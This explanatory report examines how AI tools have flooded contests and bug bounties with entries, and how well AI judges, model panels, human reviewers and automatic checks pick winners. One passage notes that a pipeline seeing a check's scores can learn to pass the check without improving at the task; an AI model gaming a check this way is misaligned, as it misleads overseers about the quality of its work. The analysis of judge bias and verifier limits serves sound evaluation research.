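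More judges mean more time per entry only if they divide the entries among themselves. If total hours stay the same and each entry gets twice as many readings, each reading is half as long. Additional judges can also broaden what a panel notices if they know different things. At the engineering firm, panels with more varied expertise were more willing to fund novel projects. Including a panel member from the applicant's own office did not have that effect.

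Piezunka suggests collecting fewer ideas, perhaps 100 from an extremely diverse range of people instead of 10,000 from anyone. That would save judges time and attention, but it would also weaken the parallel path effect. If quality is normally distributed, the best idea's expected quality drops from 3.85 standard deviations above average to 2.51. The smaller pool therefore leads to a better choice only if judges are at least 53% more accurate with it, for example with a ρ of 0.62 instead of 0.4.

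## What happened to open calls when entrants began using AI?

Until recently, the work of preparing an entry helped keep numbers down, because people seldom spend days on something they expect to lose. AI tools have removed much of that work. Several open calls have since received many more entries, and some organisers have responded by closing them or limiting what each person can send.

### More entries on Kaggle and Freelancer

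Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Everyone Can Submit* that competition rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, both in the Playground Series, a set of practice contests on the data-science platform Kaggle, and in contests on Freelancer. Kaggle's servers score predictions automatically, much as Netflix's did, so an extra entry requires little from the organiser beyond computing time. Freelancer is a marketplace where clients run contests for logos and other designs, and somebody has to look at the entries.

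The table uses the company's own figures, from Freelancer (2024), its *1H25 Business Update* (2025), Freelancer (2025) and its *FY25 Business Update* (2026), and two notes by Edison Group, both called *Freelancer*. The company pays Edison for this investment research. A bid is a freelancer's offer to do a job, while a contest entry is usually a finished piece of work.

| Period | Entries per contest | Bids per project |
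|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | 42 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 536 | 50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 722 | 56 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 846 | 57 |
| All of 2025 | 761 | 54 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 862 | 51 |

A client who gave each entry ten seconds would have needed just under an hour in 2023 and more than two hours in 2025.

The increase seems to have started only in the second half of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. The growth rates published with these figures imply about 317 entries per contest in early 2024 and 339 that spring, no more than in 2023. Entries clearly rose after that, but the published rates don't fully agree on how fast. The company reported growth of 50.7% for 2025 in its annual update, but growth above 100% in its updates for the second and third quarters.

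Bids per project rose only 29% between 2023 and 2025, while contest entries more than doubled. One possible reason is that bidding already took little effort. In its *3Q22 Business Update* (2022), published a month before ChatGPT, Freelancer complained that automated bidding software had started an arms race to bid first on each project. Some of the software ran on machines close to the company's servers to save fractions of a second. Clients were frustrated, and penalties and captchas (tests meant to stop bots) had caused new problems. The company says it solved the bot problem that August, but by February 2026 it was planning measures against "AI-enhanced bid spam".

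### Did the entries get better?

The best data on both the number and quality of entries come from Product Hunt, a website where people launch software products and users vote on them. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) analysed 160,143 launches. Annual launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and by 2025 were nearly double the 2022 level. People working alone accounted for most of the growth.

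The share of solo products that received an update within a year of launch fell from 4.9% before ChatGPT to 3% afterwards. The newer products combined features in slightly more unusual ways, but teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, even though their share of all launches fell by two percentage points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI made it easier to enter but not to reach the top. The top-ten result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because growth in the number of launches could by itself have raised teams' share of the top ten. Teams were already more common at higher ranks, and the top ten became more selective, going from the best of about 80 launches a day in 2022 to the best of about 113 in 2023. Larger teams may also have more friends to vote for them. The rankings cannot show whether the best product of the day improved, because a daily top ten always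 contains ten products.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions among entrants. *Threatened by AI* describes a design-contest platform that introduced an AI system. Designers with no record of success entered more contests, but their work did not improve. Successful designers submitted more designs within each contest, and their designs became more complex and emotionally expressive. This resembles Körpeoğlu and Cho's prediction that the strongest entrants respond to competition by working harder. But both reactions give the seeker more designs to review, and complexity is only a rough indicator of how well a design suits the client.

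The seeker's choice of what to reward still matters when people write with AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people wrote stories with or without AI help. AI raised technical quality under every reward scheme. In one experiment, AI-assisted writers rewarded for originality produced more varied stories than those rewarded for technical quality, even when the researchers compared stories with the same quality score. The stories written for originality were modestly lower in technical quality. A seeker worried about receiving many similar entries may be able to get more variety by rewarding originality.

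AI doesn't always increase the number of contributions. *Engagement or entanglement* (2025) reports that after generative AI arrived, online question-and-answer communities had fewer users and fewer posts, but the questions were better and more complex. People with less expertise contributed less, presumably because many of them now put their simpler questions to a chatbot. A chatbot cannot replace a contest in the same way, because people still have to enter the contest to win the prize.

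### When a careful pitch stops being informative

Many open calls ask for a written proposal first, and evaluators have often treated a careful proposal as a sign of a capable author. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether careful proposals are still a reliable sign of ability, using applications for coding jobs on Freelancer. They had a language model rate how closely each application was tailored to the job, and used click data to see how long the applicant had spent on it.

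Before language models were widespread, tailoring an application to the job predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job successfully. Employers therefore valued tailoring. An application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

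Galdin and Silbert estimate that the old signal had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, a correlation of about 0.17. By the formula for judge accuracy, an employer looking only for ability among 50 applicants would hire someone 1.24 standard deviations above average using the old signal, but only 0.39 above using the visible characteristics. No realistic increase in the number of applicants would make up the difference.

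Real employers also care about price, so Galdin and Silbert simulated the whole market with the signal removed. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Yet employers were no worse off overall, because wages fell by 5%. A contest seeker would probably fare worse, since a cheaper winner doesn't help much when the seeker needs an excellent one. The simulation is an extreme case, however, because it assumes that employers learn nothing from writing and find no substitute, such as a trial task.

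### Who pays for a cheap entry?

Suppose a company pays outsiders $500 for each genuine security flaw they report, and investigating and writing up a suspected flaw takes $200 worth of work. A report is worth sending only if it has at least a 40% chance of being right. If AI cuts the cost of that work to $1, a report with a 1 in 500 chance becomes worth sending.

If an engineer needs an hour to rule out a false report, the company could spend about 500 hours finding one real flaw among reports of that kind. The sender saves $199 per report, and the company now has to decide which suspicions are worth pursuing. (These numbers are invented, and many senders are more careful.) Offering a smaller reward would not by itself solve the problem, because even $50 would justify sending a report with a 1 in 50 chance of being right.

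### Google pauses an open call for bugs

In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who find security flaws. Unlike in a contest, every valid report can earn a reward, but the company still has to pick out the good submissions.

In August 2022 Google started a bug bounty for its open-source software, including the programming language Go. Rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). In March 2026 Google warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports", according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach or that hardly mattered. Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped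 paying for some less serious flaws.

Earlier measures weren't enough, and on 1 October 2026 Google's open-source bug bounty stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google gave no percentage, and "the vast majority" refers only to automated submissions, so we can't infer from it what share of all reports was invalid.

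The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning how the software is built and distributed, and will deal with everything it received before October. Its other bounties remain open, including one that pays for security improvements instead of reports. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Other organisers have made similar decisions. The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions because of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) lists the software project curl, Intel and the bounty platform HackerOne among those that have suspended paid programmes.

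Google also needs outsiders less than it once did. Keverenge notes that one of Google's own AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications. Outsiders are then worth using only if they are cheaper than an in-house search or look in different places, as in Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error projects. They may no longer be cheaper once Google counts the hours it spends checking their reports.

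### Valid reports multiplied too

Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, argues in *Needle problem?* (2026) that AI has made it easier both to find real flaws and to send nonsense. He roughly estimates that valid and invalid reports have each increased tenfold. He also cites figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue, where submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist.

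At those rates, Microsoft spends at least 2,400 hours a month on reports that lead nowhere, roughly the working time of 15 full-time engineers. When it received 1,000 reports a month, even a 42% rate would have taken only 420 hours. The time spent on bad reports can therefore grow nearly sixfold even as their share falls.

Even valid reports can arrive faster than a team can review them. For example, a team that can examine 1,000 reports a month, 76% of them valid, would find 760 real flaws. If 10,000 reports arrived with the same share valid and the team picked at random, it would still find about 760 and leave about 6,840 valid reports unread. The team gains from the larger pool only if it can quickly tell which reports matter most.

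Google also seems to be receiving more valid reports. According to SecurityWeek, the company cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of their previous size, but expects its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Many more people finding real flaws would explain this, although Google also raised some rewards for Android, which would increase the total anyway.

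A correct report is useful only once somebody fixes the flaw. If the imagined team's colleagues can repair 500 flaws a month, 260 of the 760 it finds will join a second queue, for repair, no matter how accurately the team checked them. Something like this may be happening at Google. Keverenge reports that GrapheneOS, a project that develops a security-focused version of Android, describes Google as "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models have found inside and outside the company, and says the volume is affecting how Google handles Android's security fixes.

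According to Ellis, the most common response is to restrict submissions, for example by limiting researchers with weaker reputations or taking reports one at a time. He accepts such limits as a stopgap but considers them the wrong long-term answer. Checking a false alarm takes an hour, while turning away a real flaw leaves the software exposed and may discourage its finder from reporting again. Bounty queues were therefore designed to take every plausible report seriously, which was manageable when plausible but wrong reports were rare. His case against limits is stronger for security than for most contests, where a seeker who misses one good entry can usually choose another. But in either setting, a limit per person does little if most of the growth comes from many people sending one entry each.

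### What before-and-after figures can show

The counts are good evidence that evaluators have more work, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the whole increase, because other things changed at the same time.

Edison Group reports that new projects on Freelancer fell by 18% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If contests fell as much and the total number of entries stayed the same, entries per contest would have risen by 22% even without AI. The reported rise was 72%, so falling demand could explain part of it but not most. In its results for the first half of 2026, Freelancer blames the marketplace's decline on stricter login checks, lost search rankings and payment faults, any of which could also have changed who took part.

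The rules also changed, which affected what counted as a bad entry. Google stopped paying for some minor flaws in March, so a report that might have earned a reward in February could earn nothing afterward. A rising share of invalid reports may therefore partly reflect a stricter standard.

AI also gave people new things to make. Some of the extra launches on Product Hunt were probably products built on language models, which would have increased the total even if nobody had used AI to write anything.

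Comparisons within a platform help with some of these problems. Kim and colleagues compared solo makers with teams, which rules out explanations that affected both groups equally, and Galdin and Silbert could see which applicants had used the platform's AI tool. Neither comparison measures whether the best submission improved. A platform could test this by giving the same judges undated old and new entries to similar briefs and comparing the best from each period.

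## Can AI models judge the entries instead?

Contests can relieve overloaded judges by collecting fewer ideas or by having a language model read the entries. A model does not get tired, costs little per entry, and can mark each entry in a fresh session, so being read first doesn't put an entry at a disadvantage.

An AI judge can be less accurate than people and still choose a better entry, because it can read everything. Suppose a contest attracts 1,000 entries and the staff have time to read only 50, picked at random. With a ρ of 0.6, they can expect to choose an entry 1.35 standard deviations above average. An AI judge that reads all 1,000 does better on average if its ρ is above 0.42.

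The drawback of a single AI judge is that it repeats its mistakes across the whole pool. If 20 people split the entries equally, one reader's bias towards confident prose affects only a twentieth of them, while the same bias in a model that reads them all affects every entry. Such a bias can change who wins because only some entries have the favoured feature. A bias that raised all scores equally would leave the ranking the same.

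### Do AI ratings agree with people's?

In *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT rate work by about 30 professionals from the creative industries. Roughly ten did each of three tasks, which involved drawing, mathematics and storytelling under set constraints. ChatGPT gave each piece a creativity score from 1 to 10 in 20 separate sessions, without a rubric. Four human judges had already scored the same pieces without knowing who made them.

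With ChatGPT added, the panel agreed about as well as all-human panels usually do, even when ChatGPT's scores came from its least consistent session. Agreement was strongest for the drawings and weakest for the stories, on which the human judges also differed most. ChatGPT's scores were higher than the human judges' and varied less.

Higher scores matter if entries have to reach a fixed mark, or if people score some entries and the model scores others. Less variation helps if it reflects less random error, but not if the model gives good and middling work nearly the same score. A panel of mostly people will look fairly consistent even if the model adds little. The study had only about ten pieces per task, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT would find the best of 1,000.

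A much larger test covered 1,220 papers from 110 economics journals. Four models, most of them from 2024, produced more than 29,000 ratings from the text alone, and papers from more prestigious journals tended to score higher. In a second experiment, the researchers attached different authors and universities to 330 papers. Three of the four models rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a prominent man or an elite university than when it carried no names. A seeker can avoid that bias by removing names before the model reads the entries. The link between ratings and journal prestige is harder to interpret, because prestige depends on human referees and the models may have learned only what referees like, not how to tell which papers are right.

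AI models can also write useful criticism. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did an AI judge. The editors' preference is stronger evidence because the AI judge was grading another model's prose. GPT-5.5 judged reviews written by Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The experiment did not cover publication decisions, and a reviewer can write helpful comments on every paper without being able to tell which paper is best.

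### Fitting a judge to scientists' preferences

A seeker could instead train an AI judge on its own experts' ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried this with 63 researchers at Duke University. An AI system generated 100 research ideas for each researcher. An AI evaluator then scored the ideas on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and picked six. The researcher rated those six along with one idea from a published paper.

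Zhang and colleagues then fitted the evaluator to the ratings and had it choose six ideas from the same 100. Each researcher rated these six ideas, typically about three weeks after the first round. They also rated the same published idea again, without having been warned that it would reappear.

The fitted evaluator showed no clear improvement. Its choices scored 0.29 points higher out of ten than the first selection, but people also rated the published idea 0.44 points higher than before, though it had not changed. After the team subtracted each person's change on that idea, the evaluator's choices scored 0.16 points lower than the first selection, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

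Fitting may still help. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45, and the rise in the published idea's rating could be due to chance. On average, nearly three of the six ideas appeared in both selections, which left less room for improvement. But without the repeated idea, the team could easily have reported a success.

Fitting the evaluator reduced its error in predicting ratings of ideas outside the training data from 15.35 to 1.86. Much of that improvement may have come from correcting scores that were uniformly too high or too low, which doesn't change how the ideas rank.

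People's inconsistency also limits how well any AI judge can predict their ratings. The two ratings of the published idea had a reliability of 0.59, on a scale similar to a correlation. By the earlier reasoning about pairs of judges, a single rating therefore correlates at about 0.77 with the person's settled opinion. Even an AI judge whose scores matched that opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with the person's next rating.

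### Order, length, polish and self-preference

In most tests of AI judges, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. To measure *position bias*, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second), researchers show each pair in both orders. A judge without this bias then picks each position half the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 models this way in *Reliability without Validity*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B and another biased model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, so a seeker who checked only for consistency would have approved both.

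Position bias seems to have nearly disappeared from the newest judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared language models from 2024 and 2026 and found that the 2026 models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

Their method also works for other biases. They start with a pair of answers, one known to be better, add something irrelevant, such as a fake citation, and count how often the verdict changes. Then they subtract how often it changes when the judge sees the same prompt twice. If the citation changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 2%, the bias is 10 percentage points. They put some of these additions on the better answer as well as the worse one, because a judge that marks down long answers or citations would look unbiased if only the worse answer had them.

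Studies disagree on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length, below 0.011 for every model, whereas studies from 2023 had reported a large bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that models judging images as well as text were influenced even more by wordiness than by the order of the answers.

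Different methods may explain the disagreement. Norman and colleagues looked at ordinary answers that happened to differ in length, while the other two studies used answers that researchers had padded without improving them. A judge could do well on ordinary answers and still favor padded ones. A longer answer can also be better. When *Judging the Judges* compared complete answers with truncated ones, all five models usually chose the complete version.

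Polish is a particular concern in contests because AI tools now let anyone submit a polished entry. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges. They also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 language models, which would appeal to a seeker with 10,000 entries, but all eight were biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

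*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. It is hard to measure because a model's answers may really be better, so researchers compare how several judges rate the same answers. *MM-JudgeBias* found that models tended to score their own outputs higher. In *Judging the Judges*, the pattern varied by model and did not always favour the judge's own family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge whose answer it is reading can bias the verdict in either direction.

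In an open contest, a judging model's preference for its own outputs would reward entrants who happened to use the same model. When one model both writes and judges all the candidates, they all get the same advantage, so the bias matters less. It could still do harm if the model favoured its most typical outputs over its unusual ones.

General rankings of AI judges are a poor guide to choosing one. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth at picking answers that were objectively correct. A seeker would learn more by testing a judge on entries it has received in the past, if the seeker knows how they turned out.

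### Why ten copies of one judge are not ten judges

A seeker can run an AI judge ten times and average the scores, but as with a panel of people, this reduces only the errors that differ from one score to the next. Any mistake the model makes in every run remains.

The same problem affects different models that make similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, then:

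effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges count as ten if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), but as only one if their errors are identical (r = 1). As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.5, even a thousand judges count as no more than two.

The table applies the formula to ten judges, each with a ρ of 0.5, choosing from 100 candidates. One of these judges alone would choose a candidate 1.25 standard deviations above average.

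| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number of judges | ρ of the average score | Expected quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.88 | 2.20 |
| 0.21 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 1.84 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

The last row uses an invented correlation for ten runs of one model that mostly repeats its mistakes. The two middle rows use correlations from real panels, although they gave right-or-wrong verdicts instead of scores. Hossain and colleagues measured the 0.21 correlation among five small open models, each given two prompts.

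The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel did no better than its best single member. Rewording the prompt did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

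Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on the same kind of task. This comparison favors people, because the right answer was whatever most of those same people chose. If a sentence was ambiguous and every model took the less popular reading, that counted as a shared error. But the nine models were still equivalent to only about two judges on a different task with fixed correct answers.

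More capable models can make even more similar mistakes. On one benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although the models came from three different companies, together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

Adding weaker judges can help if they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies still did better alone, at 93.3%. On a second benchmark, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better. Independence therefore helps, but a large enough loss of accuracy can outweigh it.

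### People who see AI advice tend to follow it

Human reviewers could supply the independent judgement that a panel of models lacks. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested how people judge with AI advice. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs contests for social ventures. They asked 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community to decide which of 48 submissions to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge should advance.

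Screeners judged solutions alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with both a recommendation and a written explanation. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, on randomly chosen solutions.

Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a solution. When GPT-4 recommended failing a solution on objective criteria, which concerned facts, adding an explanation did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. On subjective criteria, which depended on opinion, people followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with an explanation. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. People who clicked more while examining GPT-4's criticisms on objective criteria were more likely to overrule them, which suggests that at least some people were checking the facts.

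Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post on a later version of the study, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation about 75% of the time when they could see it. People who could not see it made the same decision 54% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so the advice changed many decisions.

Versions of the study differ on whether those changes were improvements. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that people made better decisions with either kind of advice than alone, and that explanations did not improve the decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes newer results in which only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. Explanations led screeners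 to reject more solutions that an expert panel would have passed.

All versions report that explanations increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than bare recommendations did. But the study measured quality by the expert panel's opinion, so it cannot show whether the rejected solutions would have succeeded. Wrongful rejections are still a concern for a seeker looking for one outstanding entry, because later rounds can remove a weak entry but cannot recover a good one already rejected.

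### When explanations help

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) also found that written explanations made people rely more on AI predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The explanations had no meaningful effect on people's accuracy.

The result was very different with law school admission questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the model's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a smaller benefit. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but people overruled wrong advice about 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference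 that could be due to chance.

Explanations may help when readers can check them, which would reconcile these results. A logic question contains everything needed to test the argument. A claim that a health project lacks originality is much harder to check, and explanations influenced the MIT Solve screeners most on claims of that kind. The form of the explanation also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered* (2026), ordinary explanations made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they were shown arguments both for and against the AI's answer.

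Expertise does not seem to protect people from deferring to the system. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that experts were as likely as novices to accept weaker evidence when the system gave a recommendation first.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis work on a dataset with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible, but a seeker could not have told from the specialists' written reasons how much of the judgement was their own.

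### Should people stay in the decision?

The best argument for keeping people involved is that their errors may differ from the model's. Suppose a person and an AI judge each have a ρ of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated. If the seeker averages their scores, ρ rises to 0.63, and the expected quality of the candidate chosen from 100 rises from 1.25 to 1.59. If the person copies the AI's score, the expected quality stays at 1.25.

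Copying can also make people too confident. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes MIT research showing that an AI assistant can make a person's decisions worse if the person does not realise the assistant is repeating their own beliefs. The person takes the agreement as fresh evidence, as a seeker might when ten models that share a blind spot agree.

Better AI judges will not necessarily make human checks more effective. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, as an AI system becomes more reliable, it gets harder and more expensive to motivate people to supervise it. Someone who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

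If people are meant to give a second opinion, they should score the entries before they see the AI's verdict. This takes up the time that AI advice was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for a shortlist. For the rest of a large pool, people who only approve recommendations may add little to the AI's judgement. A seeker can test this by including some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers overturn. In both the law school and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiments, people corrected fewer than half of the wrong recommendations.

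## What goes wrong when an automatic check picks the winner?

Many AI pipelines run each candidate through a test suite or another automatic check and submit one that passes. This is fast and inexpensive, but a check that works well on ten candidates can fail badly on 1,000. If the pipeline has access to the check's scores during the search, it can also get better at passing the check without getting better at the task.

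### A ceiling that more candidates cannot raise

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ (tau) the share of correct candidates that the check accepts, and f its false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. If the candidates are independent, all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

chance that the pool contains a correct candidate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

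Of all candidates, a share pτ are correct and pass, while a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. So:

chance that an accepted candidate is correct = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p is 1%, τ is 90% and f is 5%. Among 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct, and the check accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted candidates are correct. If f is 0.5% instead, the check accepts about 50 wrong candidates, and about 65% of the accepted ones are correct.

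The second formula does not include N because a pool ten times as large contains ten times as many correct candidates that pass and ten times as many wrong ones that pass, so the proportion of passing candidates that are correct stays the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if a pipeline picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of success is this proportion multiplied by the chance that the check accepts at least one candidate. The table applies this result to the same example.

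| Pool size (N) | Pool contains a correct candidate | Chosen candidate is correct, f = 5% | f = 0.5% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% | 48.7% | 59.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 64.5% | over 99.9% |

With ten candidates, the false positive rate hardly matters, because the pool seldom contains anything correct to find. With 1,000, it decides the result.

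Lowering f helps much more than raising τ. If the check with an f of 5% accepted every correct candidate instead of 90% of them, the ceiling would rise only from 15% to 17%. Generating more candidates can make up for the correct ones the check rejects, but it also produces more wrong ones. An accepted candidate is more likely right than wrong only if f is below pτ/(1 − p), which is about 0.9% here. If only one candidate in 1,000 were correct, f would have to be below about 0.09%, so harder problems need stricter checks.

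A strict check can backfire when there are few candidates. Iyengar studied an AI checker that scored an agent's repairs to real software. When the agent made only one attempt at each problem, discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and there were no others to choose from. Raising the pass mark lowers both f and τ, and a plot of τ against f at every pass mark is called an ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the shape of this curve determines how accurate best-of-N is on a given problem.

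Both formulas are too optimistic if a seeker uses an average p for problems of varying difficulty. According to Iyengar, one small model solved mathematics problems in 27% of tries on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

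### Repeated sampling and its first critics

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling helped the models of the time. An open model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250 attempts, beating the single-attempt record of 43%. The projects' own test suites determined which attempts had succeeded.

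Without such tests, much of the benefit was lost. Brown and colleagues had another model answer 128 mathematics problems. When they raised the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote and with trained scoring models. The share of problems for which the chosen answer was correct rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, even with the method that improved most. The extra correct answers were mostly too rare to win a vote.

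The software experiment used the same tests to choose the winners and grade them, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a success. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used different tests for each step. They had models write programs for short exercises, at least 200 per exercise on one benchmark. They chose among the programs with the benchmark's original tests and graded the chosen ones with a larger hidden set. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong if they came from a weaker model. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

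When Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by using a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. On easy exercises, an early attempt usually passes the check and is usually correct. The exercises that remain unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, an exercise is worth attempting only if its ceiling is above 50%, so at a ceiling of 15% the best number of attempts is zero.

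Better models write fewer wrong programs, but tests catch a smaller share of the wrong ones. Iyengar reanalysed results from 17 models on the same exercises and found that the false positive rate f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's failures are often near misses that only a thorough test would catch. Its accepted programs can still be more reliable. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and the tests accept every correct program, then at those rates about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. A seeker who switches to a better model should nevertheless measure f again.

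### Flipping a verifier's verdicts

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the damage from false verdicts. A small language model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. Hou randomly reversed some of a verifier's verdicts on these answers, then used the altered verdicts to choose among them.

| How the answer was chosen | Questions answered correctly |
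|---|---|
| Verifier with no verdicts flipped | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| Verifier with 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |
| Verifier with 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| One answer at random | 20.9% |

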